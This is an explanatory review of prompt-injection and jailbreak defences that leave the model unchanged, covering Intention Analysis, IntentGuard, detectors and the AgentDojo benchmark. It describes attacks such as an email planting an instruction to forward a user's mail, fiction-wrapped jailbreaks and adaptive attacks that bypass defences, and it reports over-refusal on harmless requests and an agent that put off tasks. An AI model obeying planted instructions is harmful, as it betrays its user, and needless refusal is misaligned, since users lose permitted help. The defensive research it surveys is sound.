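# Defences against prompt injection that leave the model unchanged: intention analysis, detectors in front of APIs, and black-box prompting

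## Prompt injection and defences that leave the model unchanged

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. The name dates from 2022, when developers were starting to build products that fed language models text from emails, web pages and documents. Anyone who controls part of that text can try to steer the model with it. The results range from a slanted summary to an assistant that sends private files to a stranger.

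Most companies that build such products use a model they do not own. They reach it through an API (application programming interface), a service that takes in a prompt and returns the model's output, and they usually cannot retrain it. They can change the wording and layout of the prompt, call the model more than once, or screen text before it reaches the model. How well these measures protect a product depends on how a language model takes in text.

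### One sequence for everything

Suppose a user has an assistant that can read and send email. The developer has given it a system prompt, the standing instructions that define the model's job. The user asks for a summary of the latest email from a supplier, and the application fetches it. Most of the email is about a late delivery, but a sentence near the end instructs any assistant that processes the message to forward the user's other mail to an outside address.

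The email is external content, meaning text from a third party that an application places in the model's input. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, write the joining step as

P = Combine(T, C, f(I))

where I is the user's instruction, f(I) the form into which the application puts it, C the external content and T a template with the developer's own wording. The attacker's instruction sits inside C. The application has no idea that it is there, so it copies the hostile sentence into the prompt P along with the news about the delivery, and sends P to the model.

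The model receives P as a single sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. Chat APIs use role tags to mark which text comes from the developer, the user or a tool, and model developers train their models to give some roles more authority than others. But the tags are tokens in the same sequence, and the training makes the model tend to respect this ranking without guaranteeing that it will.

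David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a web form and the database behind it executes that text as a command. Developers can solve this properly with parameterised queries, which pass the text to the database separately from the command, so that it is never executed. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged component that a less privileged party can manipulate into using its privileges for them. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the weakness. Detection, training and marking data all impose a distinction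 between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one, and he advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how badly models do in practice at telling sources apart. They trained probes, small classifiers that estimate each token's role from a model's internal activations. They trained them on identical passages wrapped in five different role tags, so that only the tag differed. Then they ran the probes on text whose style didn't match its tag, such as a tool output phrased like a user's request. The probes mostly assigned it to the role it sounded like. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. So a model may give a sentence in the supplier's email a user's authority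 simply because it sounds like a user wrote it.

Prompt injection is a worse problem for agents, which are systems in which the model chooses and calls tools, such as "read email" or "send email", over several steps. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model generates a tool call, the software runs it, and the result goes back into the same context from which the model generates its next call. If the assistant opens an email that contains a hostile sentence, that sentence is still in the context when the model chooses its next action.

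### Who attacks and who is harmed

In direct prompt injection the hostile text comes from the user, while in indirect prompt injection it is hidden in external content that the model reads for a user, as in the mailbox example. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, and its scenarios already included email assistants that both read and send messages. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the victim of indirect injection is often the model's own user.

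A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce content its safety policy forbids. Prompt leakage occurs when a model reveals its system prompt or other hidden context to a user who asks for it. The hidden context may include a company's instructions, or documents that the application retrieved and placed in the prompt.

| Threat | Who writes the hostile text | Who usually bears the harm | In the mailbox assistant |
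|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | The user | The operator | The user gets it to drop the developer's rules and do other work |
| Indirect injection | A third party | The user | An email gets it to forward private mail |
| Jailbreak | The user | The public | The user gets it to write forbidden content |
| Prompt leakage | The user | The operator | The user gets it to reveal its system prompt |

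Writers use the term "prompt injection" differently. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025), an entry in a widely used list of security risks, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) objects to using one term for the other, writing in a headline that the two "are not the same thing". *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions* (Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) classes prompt leakage as an injection attack.

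Results on one of these threats do not automatically carry over to another. A jailbreak usually asks for something recognisably harmful, so a defence can look for harmful subject matter. Forwarding mail is an ordinary task for an email assistant, and the user might request it tomorrow; only the source of the instruction is wrong. A study showing that a method blocks jailbreaks is therefore very little evidence that it would stop an instruction hidden in the supplier's email. A request for the system prompt can also look innocent, and a prompt that tells the model to distrust external content does not help when the attacker is the user.

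### Where the three families of defence act

An inference-only defence operates while the protected model is in use and does not change its weights, the numerical values learned during training. A black-box defence is an inference-only defence that needs only the model's inputs and outputs, as provided by an API. A method that monitors the model's internal activations is inference-only but not black-box, so a customer of an ordinary API cannot run it.

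In papers on attacks, "black-box" instead describes the attacker's access to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who know a model's parameters, those who get its output probabilities, and those who get only its text. If a model's weights are public, an application's defence may treat the model as a black box while the attacker studies the weights.

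The two main alternatives to these defences are retraining the model and restricting the agent's permissions. Retraining makes the model less likely to act on instructions in external content, but requires access to the weights. Restricting permissions limits the damage if the model does act on them. For example, the mailbox assistant cannot forward anything if it has no tool for sending mail while it summarises, even if the model obeys the hostile sentence. David C mainly emphasises restrictions, and recommends that a model hold no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing.

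Agarwal and colleagues, reviewing earlier defences, mention three approaches that an application can put before, inside or around the model call.

A detector is a separate model that classifies text as benign or as an injection before the protected model receives it. In the example, it would examine the supplier's email, and the application could then withhold the email or warn the user.

Prompt arrangement works inside the call by changing what the protected model receives. The application might put the email and the user's request in separate dialogue turns. It might also add in-context examples that show the model how to behave, such as an email with a planted instruction followed by a summary that ignores it.

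Intention analysis adds a step around the model call. Before releasing the answer, the application has a model describe what the prompt asks for or which instructions it will follow. For the mailbox request, the description should mention only a summary. If it mentions forwarding mail, the application has reason to stop.

All three defences have drawbacks. A detector requires running another model and will sometimes block legitimate mail, examples lengthen every prompt, and a separate statement of intention adds text or an extra call. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences, from text filters to monitors on an agent's actions, and found none that combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low latency.

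A turn is one message in a conversation, but "multi-turn" is used in three ways in this literature, which causes confusion. Yi and colleagues use "multi-turn dialogue" for a defence in which the application lays out its prompt as several turns, though no conversation has taken place, to help the model distinguish the user's query from external content. Agarwal and colleagues include a similar defence, which puts the user's input in a different turn from the task instructions, but the "multi-turn" in their title refers to an attack in which the user tries to extract the prompt and then sends a follow-up message. Some intention analysis also makes two successive model calls, one for the statement of intention and one for the answer, which its developers may describe as two turns although the user sees a single exchange. A defence described as multi-turn may therefore have no reported results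 against multi-turn attacks.

### Rates and tests

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If the hostile sentence appears in 200 test emails and the assistant forwards mail in 30 of those runs, the ASR is 15%. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the test defines success. One test may require the mail to reach the attacker's address, while another may count any visible sign that the model followed the planted instruction. Nasr and colleagues warn that even the robustness numbers within their own study are not necessarily comparable across defences, because there is no common procedure.

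Evaluating a detector requires two further measures. The false positive rate is the share of benign texts that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of injections that it misses. Even a low false positive rate can make a product unusable when injections are rare. If 10 of 10,000 emails contain injections, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10% would catch nine of them but also flag about 100 benign emails, so more than nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong.

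An injection that gets past a detector can still fail, because the model may ignore it. If a detector misses 20% of injections and the model acts on 30% of those that reach it, the combined attack success rate (ASR) is 6%, provided the two failures are independent. They may well not be, since NIST cautions that detection systems can have correlated failures with the models they monitor, and an attacker will look for wording that gets past both.

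A static test evaluates a defence on a fixed set of attacks written without regard to that defence, while in an adaptive test the attackers revise their attacks in response to it. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, and they show whether a defence handles known attacks. But an attacker trying to steal the contents of a mailbox can rewrite an email as often as necessary. Using adaptive attacks, Nasr and colleagues bypassed all 12 defences they tried, most with an ASR above 90%. A low ASR on a static test is therefore best treated as a minimum requirement.

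### AgentDojo

Several studies of these defences run their tests in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four environments: an office workspace (email, calendar and files), a Slack messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. The agent gets a user task, such as counting the day's appointments, and has to call tools to solve it. The data those tools return contains a placeholder in a spot that an outsider could plausibly control, and the test fills it with an instruction that serves the attacker's goal.

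Ordinary code then checks the outcome by examining the model's output and comparing the state of the environment before and after the run, to see, for example, whether the transfer went out or the email reached the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred this to having a language model judge the result, since an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

The first version of AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Each environment pairs each of its user tasks with each of its attacker goals, which gives 629 security cases in total. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 in version 1.2.1, and all the growth is in the workspace environment, from 240 pairs to 560. Some of the new pairs probably come from *agentdojo inspect*, a US government extension of the benchmark whose added workspace tasks on mass data theft have since been merged into the original. *Render Before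 Reading* (2026) reports a similar total on the same version, 910 trials per model and input channel, but these are 130 pairs, each run with seven attack templates.

AgentDojo reports three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task without harmful side effects, and the targeted attack success rate (ASR) is the share in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Later papers sometimes drop the side-effect condition. *SecOPD* counts success on the user's task under injection regardless of side effects, so an assistant that wrote a good summary but also forwarded the mail as the attacker wanted would raise both the utility score and the ASR.

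The utility scores matter because an agent that does nothing also has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. In *Render Before Reading*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero under the default system prompt, but its run records showed that it often put off financial actions when the request left details open. A reader who saw only the ASR would have credited the model with resisting the attacks. To reduce this inaction, the researchers switched to a system prompt that told the agent it had enough information to act.

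The first AgentDojo results, on OpenAI's GPT-4o, are dated but show the trade-offs. A detector flagged so much harmless text that utility fell significantly. Repeating the user's request after each tool call worked reasonably well against the stock attack, though Debenedetti and colleagues doubted that it would withstand an adaptive one. A tool filter, which had the model choose the tools it needed before it saw any external content, cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. The filter restricts the model's permissions, but in 17% of cases the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack.

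Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that new attacks could be added as defences changed. Many studies use only the attacks that come with it, which makes it a static test, and *AutoDojo* (2026) argues that fixed attack strings account for part of the protection that most defences report. Wang and colleagues object that the user requests in existing benchmarks mostly spell out everything the agent must do, which makes any defence that simply blocks external content look better than it is. Real users ask an assistant to deal with whatever a supplier's email requests, and then the email has to influence what the assistant does. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses alongside AgentDojo, includes helpful third-party instructions, so a defence that ignores every instruction in an email will fail some of the user's tasks.

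## Intention Analysis: asking the model what a prompt wants before it answers

Many jailbreaks hide a forbidden request inside a longer text, such as a role for the model to play or a story for it to continue. In *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) assume that these prompts work because the model attends to the disguise and misses the request. Their defence, Intention Analysis, makes the model describe the request before answering it. It needs only an ordinary API, so a developer can add it to an existing product by replacing one call with two.

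### The two calls

In the analysis call, the application puts an instruction in front of the user's text. It tells the model to identify the essential intention behind the query with a focus on safety, ethics and legality, to begin its reply with "The essential intention of the query is", and not to answer the query yet:

R_st1 = LLM(P_sys, I_rec ⊕ P_usr)

Here P_sys is the system prompt, P_usr is the user's prompt (in these tests, usually the whole jailbreak), I_rec is the instruction to recognise the intention, and ⊕ joins two texts end to end. R_st1 is the model's reply, which should contain the intention.

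In the answer call, the application sends that whole exchange back with one more instruction, I_ct:

R_st2 = LLM(P_sys, I_rec ⊕ P_usr, R_st1, I_ct)

After the model has identified the intention, I_ct instructs it to answer the query directly and keep strictly to its own security restrictions. R_st2 is the answer for the user. Neither instruction includes a safety policy. Zhang and colleagues found that a detailed policy made the calls much more expensive for very little benefit, and they assume that training has already taught the model what is unsafe.

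In one example, the prompt casts the model as a con artist and asks for a message to accomplices about a fake animal charity. Without a defence, Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, wrote the message. With Intention Analysis, it said in the analysis call that the prompt's essential intention was to produce text promoting fraud, then refused in the answer call.

The formulas show two weak points. P_usr appears in both calls, so the model reads the attacker's text both when it works out the intention and when it answers. Also, nothing outside the model checks R_st1, so if the model describes a crime in the analysis call and then helps with it in the answer call, the application still releases the answer.

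### Results on the models of 2023 and 2024

Zhang and colleagues tested seven open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which they accessed through its API. All eight date from 2023 or the first half of 2024 and are several generations behind those applications use today, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The researchers used five main sets of jailbreaks. The DAN set has 1,560 prompts, built from jailbreaks people had shared in online communities. SAP200 has 1,600 prompts on eight sensitive topics, which its developers generated semi-automatically. DeepInception wraps a request in layers of fiction. GCG and AutoDAN are programs that search for attack text. The researchers could not run AutoDAN on GPT-3.5 or on the two largest open models, so the averages for those three models cover only the other four sets.

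Two of the baselines are useful comparisons because they also add text to the prompt but need only one call. Self-reminder, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds an instruction to be a responsible assistant and not to generate harmful content. In-context defence, which Wei and colleagues proposed the same year, adds examples of a model refusing harmful requests. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, that Zhang and colleagues report.

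| Model | No defence | Self-reminder | In-context defence | Intention Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | 72.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 2.92 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 23.5 | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 13.8 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Vicuna-7B | 79.0 | 48.0 | 32.4 | 2.85 |
| Vicuna-13B | 82.1 | 49.8 | 53.0 | 1.11 |
| MPT-30B-Chat | 70.0 | 51.3 | 45.6 | 8.34 |
| DeepSeek-67B-Chat | 60.0 | 5.40 | 29.2 | 3.73 |
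| GPT-3.5 | 3.96 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

The average ASR across the eight models fell from about 51% to about 2%. The gap between Intention Analysis and the methods that use less compute was largest on models with little safety training. On Vicuna-7B, for example, AutoDAN succeeded 98.5% of the time against self-reminder and 88% against in-context defence, but only 10.5% against Intention Analysis.

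On the two Llama models and GPT-3.5, however, in-context defence already brought the average down to 0.31% or less, so a second call could improve almost nothing. The GPT-3.5 row is the closest match for a developer who uses a commercial model through an API, and the choice among the three defences hardly matters there.

The second call also takes time. On Vicuna-7B the average rose from 10.2 to 17.3 seconds per sample, and on GPT-3.5 from 6.1 to 8.3. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a cheaper variant, in which a single prompt asks the model to identify the intention, consider whether it violates any guidelines, and then respond. They compared the two versions on SAP200:

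| | Vicuna-7B ASR | Vicuna-13B ASR | ChatGLM-6B ASR | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 73.4% | 65.4% | 45.8% | 13.2 |
| One call | 5.50% | 1.13% | 39.0% | 12.6 |
| Two calls | 0.31% | 1.12% | 6.12% | 19.5 |

One call worked nearly as well as two on the Vicuna models but was almost useless on ChatGLM-6B, the weakest of the three. It was also slightly faster than no defence, presumably because a refusal is shorter than the harmful answer it replaces. The researchers measured all these timings on attacks, so they may be a poor guide to running costs in a real product, where most users make legitimate requests and get full-length answers with the analysis on top.

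The one-call prompt also lets the model skip explaining the intention, so the application may never receive a statement of intention to log or check. Without that statement, the method is quite similar to a long self-reminder.

Another way to save money is to let a smaller model do the analysis. When Vicuna-7B wrote the intentions for Vicuna-13B, the ASR on SAP200 was 1.87%, compared with 1.12% when Vicuna-13B wrote its own.

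All of these tests used jailbreaks, so they provide little evidence about indirect prompt injection. The analysis call covers safety, ethics and legality, and the planted instruction in the mailbox example doesn't obviously violate any of them. The model might well report that the intention is to summarise one message and forward some others, and then do both. To catch the attack, the analysis call would have to make the model identify whose instruction it was about to follow. IntentGuard, a later method, takes this approach.

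### How much of the effect comes from understanding the prompt?

The name "Intention Analysis" suggests that the method works because the model recognises what a disguised prompt is asking for. Zhang and colleagues give some evidence for this. Most models recognised more than 90% of the intentions in SAP200, and Vicuna-13B, MPT-30B and DeepSeek-67B recognised nearly all of them.

But their measure of recognition is weak. They counted an intention as recognised if the reply began with the prescribed words, "The essential intention of the query is". They say that replies with this opening went on to analyse the query successfully, but the score only shows that the model followed a formatting instruction. Cautious models can also score lower, as Llama2-7B did because it often refused outright instead of producing the phrase.

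A better test is to corrupt the stated intention. Zhang and colleagues took the transcript of the analysis call and replaced the intention with either a meaningless placeholder or random tokens from the model's vocabulary before making the answer call. On a sample of the DAN set, the attack success rate (ASR) rose as they corrupted more of the intentions, but it stayed below 10% even when they corrupted all of them. The undefended Vicuna models had ASRs of 48% and 60% on the full set, so most of the protection remained without a correct statement of what the prompt was asking for.

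The Intention Analysis paper suggests that the format matters more than the content. It cites research on in-context learning by Min and colleagues, who found that worked examples in a prompt still help when random labels replace the correct ones, as long as the layout stays the same. I_rec, the reply and I_ct form a similar pattern, which remains when the intention is nonsense. The analogy is loose, because Min and colleagues studied several examples of a task, while Intention Analysis shows the model one earlier turn of the same conversation.

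A simpler explanation is that the safety wording accounts for much of the defence's effect. I_rec mentions safety, ethics and legality, and I_ct tells the model to stick to its security restrictions. Both instructions remained after the researchers scrambled the intention. The transcript may also have contained refusals. In all three of the Vicuna-7B examples that Zhang and colleagues print beside undefended answers, the model declined the request in the analysis call, although the instruction only asked it to describe the intention. If the scrambling replaced the intention but left a refusal like that in place, the answer call would have started with the refusal already in the conversation.

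This can't fully explain the result either, because a safety reminder on its own did much worse. Vicuna-7B had an average ASR of 48% with Self-reminder and 48.6% with a baseline that asked the model whether the query was harmful. Having the model write a reply first, and then answer with that reply in view, seems to add a lot. Running the two calls without mentioning safety would help separate this effect from that of the reminder.

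Zhang and colleagues also looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. In Vicuna-13B on the DAN set, both calls reduced the model's attention to the jailbreak text across all layers and increased its attention to the user's intention. They conclude that the method works by suppressing the model's tendency to follow the jailbreak. This fits the results, but they measured only one model. Attention weights also always sum to one, so adding any text to a prompt tends to draw some attention away from the rest. They used the maximum weight in each part of the prompt, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Placebo text of the same length would have been a useful control.

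The results for MPT-30B show that recognising intentions isn't sufficient either. The model recognised nearly all of them by the researchers' measure, but still gave harmful answers in up to 19.3% of cases, compared with as little as 0.3% for Vicuna-7B. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how safe the models were to begin with. If the recognition figures are even roughly right, the application often had a description of a harmful request before MPT-30B answered it. A separate check on that description, R_st1, might have stopped many of those answers, but Intention Analysis leaves the model under attack to decide whether to answer.

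### The cost in helpfulness

Zhang and colleagues argue that a method which leaves the weights alone avoids the trade-off between safety and helpfulness that makes safety training difficult. In the abstract of the version published in January 2025 at COLING, a computational linguistics conference, they write that the method could improve models' safety "without compromising their helpfulness". But the extra instructions change every answer users receive, even though the weights stay the same.

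The most relevant benchmark is AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests. GPT-4 compared each of the tested model's answers with one from an older OpenAI model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model won.

| Model | Without Intention Analysis | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | 28.7 | 25.3 | −3.4 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 57.5 | 57.6 | +0.1 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 78.8 | 69.6 | −9.2 |
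| Vicuna-7B | 66.2 | 63.8 | −2.4 |
| Vicuna-13B | 71.4 | 73.5 | +2.1 |
| MPT-30B-Chat | 72.1 | 70.7 | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek-67B-Chat | 86.4 | 78.6 | −7.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.3 | 76.6 | −3.7 |

With 805 requests, the standard error of a difference between two scores is around two percentage points, so most of the small changes could be noise. The drops for Llama3-8B and DeepSeek-67B are about four times the standard error, too large to plausibly be noise. The three models with the highest scores also lost the most, which is worrying. Eight models are too few to establish a pattern, but if this one held, the method would do the most damage to the capable models that people now use.

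The results on the other benchmarks look better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, all seven models tested lost between 0.6 and 1.5 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid common falsehoods, all five models tested improved. But multiple-choice scores don't measure whether answers have become vaguer or more preachy. It would be fair to say that intention analysis preserves general knowledge, but the evidence doesn't show that it "does not compromise helpfulness".

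Intention Analysis is still no worse than its rivals. On Vicuna-7B, it scored 63.8 on AlpacaEval, against 64.6 for self-reminder and 60.3 for in-context defence. It also produced better refusals. ChatGPT rated the helpfulness of its replies to DAN prompts at 8.75, and no other method got more than 5.89, because with Intention Analysis the model usually explained why it was refusing and suggested something else.

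### Refusal phrases and fixed attacks

For four of the five jailbreak sets, a program searched each answer for refusal phrases and counted the attack as failed if it found any item on its list. The list includes obvious refusals such as "I can't assist", but also single words such as "illegal" and "unethical".

This rule makes errors in both directions. It counts a rambling, useless answer as a successful attack if the answer lacks the listed phrases. It can also miss a successful attack, because a model can call something illegal and then explain how to do it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the undefended Vicuna-7B was asked for help planning a bank robbery. It warned that robbery is illegal, then offered some general steps anyway. The phrase list would have scored that answer as a refusal.

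Errors of that second kind probably favour Intention Analysis, because it tells the model to think about ethics and legality, which makes those words more likely to appear in any answer. But they can't account for the whole result. For the DAN set, Zhang and colleagues instead had GPT-3.5 rate the harmfulness of each answer on a five-point scale, and the ASR for Vicuna-7B still fell from 48.4% to 3.42%. They checked GPT-3.5's ratings against two human annotators and found about 96% agreement at the threshold they used.

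A more serious problem is that none of the main attacks was designed to get past the defence. The hand-written prompts already existed. For GCG, the researchers optimised one piece of attack text on the Vicuna models and reused it on all the others. They also tried two more unusual types of attack on GPT-3.5, one using less common languages and one using ciphers. The defence helped against both, but these attacks were fixed too. In the terms of the previous section, this was a static test, so it did not show what would happen if an attacker could see a refusal and try again.

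### Retests on newer models

In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) compared their own method with Intention Analysis, self-reminder and in-context defence. They used 100 harmful requests and tested two open models (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) and GPT-4.1-mini. They rejected refusal phrases as a measure of success and had GPT-4.1 rate each answer from 1 to 10 instead. An attack counted as successful only if the answer got a 10.

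Two of their attacks revise the prompt repeatedly. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the prompt based on the target's replies, for up to three rounds of 15 parallel attempts. Adaptive Attack changes the ending of a hand-written template for up to 1,000 steps. DeepInception, from the original tests, uses one fixed template. The table shows the ASR in per cent. For PAIR, this is the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded, so it isn't comparable with Zhang and colleagues' per-prompt rates.

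| Attack | Model | No defence | Self-reminder | In-context defence | Intention Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepInception | Qwen-2.5-7B | 63 | 11 | 68 | 0 |
| DeepInception | GPT-4.1-mini | 86 | 0 | 58 | 0 |
| PAIR | Llama-3.1-8B | 88 | 48 | 91 | 32 |
| PAIR | Qwen-2.5-7B | 99 | 97 | 100 | 89 |
| PAIR | GPT-4.1-mini | 98 | 74 | 94 | 60 |
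| Adaptive Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 82 | 91 | 17 |
| Adaptive Attack | Qwen-2.5-7B | 99 | 96 | 98 | 92 |
| Adaptive Attack | GPT-4.1-mini | 63 | 36 | 12 | 48 |

Intention Analysis worked perfectly against the fixed template on all three models, as the original results suggested it would. It gave Llama-3.1-8B substantial protection against attacks that retry, but gave Qwen-2.5-7B almost none. It usually beat the two cheaper baselines, though both did better against Adaptive Attack on GPT-4.1-mini. PAIR broke most of the baseline defences in its first round, within 15 attempts.

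The comparison should be treated with some care because Yeo and colleagues were promoting a competing method and, to save money, used the weaker one-call prompt on GPT-4.1-mini. But they kept the prompts' original wording, and the poor results for Qwen-2.5-7B came from the full two-call version.

Zhang and colleagues' examples also show how the analysis fails. In one, the attacker presents a request for hacking instructions as research for a novel. Qwen-2.5-7B's reply to the analysis call repeated this disguise as the essential intention, which it described as helping an author with an authentic story while respecting ethical and legal considerations. The model then provided the instructions. Because the reply began with the prescribed phrase, Zhang and colleagues would have counted the intention as recognised. They consider intention analysis a straightforward task for a language model,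 but that looks too optimistic when the attacker can choose a convincing story.

In other cases the analysis was right but made no difference. Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmful answers, an attack that requires access to training and so doesn't normally concern an API customer. Afterwards, Llama-3.1-8B could identify a request as harmful and still comply with it, much as MPT-30B had done.

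Intent-FT, proposed by Yeo and colleagues, trains a model to write out the intention behind a prompt before every answer, using 100 adversarial examples and a larger number of harmless ones. It reduced PAIR's success rate to 19% on Llama-3.1-8B, 22% on Qwen-2.5-7B and 40% on GPT-4.1-mini. It changes the model's weights, so it isn't an inference-only defence, but one side experiment is relevant to prompting. Yeo and colleagues took PAIR prompts that had previously succeeded and gave the original models the intentions that the trained models had written for them. This greatly reduced the prompts' success on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, but had a limited effect on Qwen-2.5-7B. So the content of the stated intention can matter after all, at least when it exposes a disguise that the model would otherwise have accepted. The scrambling experiment used older and cruder jailbreaks, for which a general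 push towards caution may have been enough.

Yeo and colleagues also measured side effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, Intention Analysis lowered scores by 4.1 points on a science test, 6.0 on school mathematics and 3.1 on graduate-level science questions. On GPT-4.1-mini, the one-call version barely lowered scores, whereas self-reminder lowered the score on the graduate-level questions by 34 points. Intention Analysis also increased refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a student asking how to "smash" an exam. Yeo and colleagues attribute these refusals to the repeated safety reminders, which fits the suspicion that the reminders also provide much of the protection.

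Later results vary just as much from model to model. *Friend or Foe* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) tested Intention Analysis on harmful requests reworded to sound like general curiosity. The attack success rate fell from 86% to 64% on Qwen-2.5-7B, from 72% to 26% on GPT-4.1, and from 78% to 6% on DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers. The DeepSeek-R1 result is odd, because the model classified 98% of such requests as ordinary requests for knowledge when given a multiple-choice question about their purpose. Either the safety wording makes the model look harder for a harmful purpose, or it makes the model refuse without finding one. Ding and colleagues also wrote a similar prompt, telling the model to analyse the user's true intent before responding, which raised Qwen-2.5-7B's refusal rate on XSTest from 4% to 16%.

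Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reactivating Alignment*, criticise defences that rely on safety prompts more generally, arguing that an attack can get the model to ignore the safety prompt or adopt a malicious role. Intention Analysis looks open to the same criticism, since the analysis call includes P_usr, which can compete with I_rec.

Chen and colleagues' own defence, SENTINEL, compares the prompt with the answer while the model is still writing it, without asking the model anything. They reason that a harmful answer has to be about the harmful request, however elaborate the disguise. SENTINEL therefore picks out the passages that match in meaning, and stops the answer if those passages produce the internal activations associated with harmful requests. On Vicuna-7B, this cut the attack success rate to between 1% and 7.3% on seven types of attack. Because SENTINEL reads activations,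 it isn't a black-box defence.

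## IntentGuard: tracing which instructions an agent means to follow

Intention Analysis checks whether a request is harmful, which is the wrong test for the mailbox attack. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces IntentGuard, which instead looks at where each instruction came from and checks whether the model intends to follow any from untrusted text.

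This also sets IntentGuard apart from detectors that search external content for anything resembling an instruction. Kang and colleagues give the example of an email in which a professor explains how to submit homework. Such a detector might flag the email, even though an assistant asked only to summarise it won't submit anything. They regard an instruction that the model ignores as a failed attack.

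### The three steps

The application first labels each part of the prompt as trusted or untrusted. In the simplest setup, the system prompt and the user's request count as trusted, and anything a tool returns counts as untrusted.

The first step is intent extraction. While reasoning, the model lists the instructions it intends to follow, and a short program extracts the list. In the mailbox example, a model that ignored the hostile sentence would list only the user's request for a summary, while a hijacked model should also list the instruction to forward the user's other mail.

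The second step, origin tracing, finds the part of the prompt that each listed instruction came from. The software slides a window across the prompt and compares the text inside it with the instruction, because the model may have changed the wording slightly and an exact search would be unreliable. The window is half as long as the instruction and moves forward by an eighth of the instruction's length. For a forwarding instruction of 16 words, the window would cover eight words and advance two at a time.

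Each window gets a similarity score between 0 and 1, based on how much its words overlap with the instruction's, ignoring order and repetition. Windows that score at least 0.7 together form the instruction's origin. In common implementations of this measure, a window scores 1 if the instruction contains all of its words, so a window only half as long as the instruction can still qualify. The request for a summary would match the user's message, while the forwarding instruction would match the sentence near the end of the untrusted email.

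In the third step, the application acts on the match. In alert mode, it warns the user that the assistant is about to forward mail because of something in the email, and waits for confirmation. In recovery mode, it masks the matching passage and runs the model again. The email now contains the news about the late delivery but no request to forward anything, so the model should just write the summary. Kang and colleagues mostly tested recovery mode.

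IntentGuard can allow the model to plan to obey the email as long as the model puts that plan on the list, so the protection depends on how complete the list is.

### Getting the model to write the list

Reasoning models generate text before they answer, and this text often mentions the instructions they are acting on. Kang and colleagues found that asking in the system prompt for a list of these instructions wasn't enough, because models didn't keep to a consistent format, so their application intervenes in the reasoning itself.

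IntentGuard begins by writing the first words of the model's reasoning, which is called prefilling. The prefilled text contains a statement that the model will first repeat all the instructions it needs to follow, and ends with the start of a list. The model continues from this text, so it tends to fill in the list.

When the model first tries to end its reasoning, the application intervenes again, replacing the end marker with a sentence about refining the list. The model then has to write a second list. This can catch an instruction that the model adopted partway through its reasoning. It also stops an attacker from making the model end its reasoning before it has listed anything. By default, the software traces every instruction on either list.

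The third intervention is an in-context demonstration of reasoning with both lists. Kang and colleagues compared three versions. One shows only the format. In another, the planted instruction appears on the first list and the model removes it from the second. In the last, the planted instruction is missing from the first list but appears on the second. All three produced usable lists, but the last gave the most protection against adaptive attacks, which often work by changing the model's intent partway through.

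That example shows a model deciding to obey an injection and openly saying so, which is a strange thing to put in a prompt but makes sense here because tracing comes afterwards. A developer who copied the example without the tracing might well make the model easier to hijack.

The ablations, which remove parts of the defence to see what each contributes, tested Qwen3-32B on AgentDojo with the strongest attack in the study. The attack success rate (ASR) was 72.3% without a defence, about 30% with only the prefilled start, under 20% with only the forced refinement at the end, and 9.2% with both.

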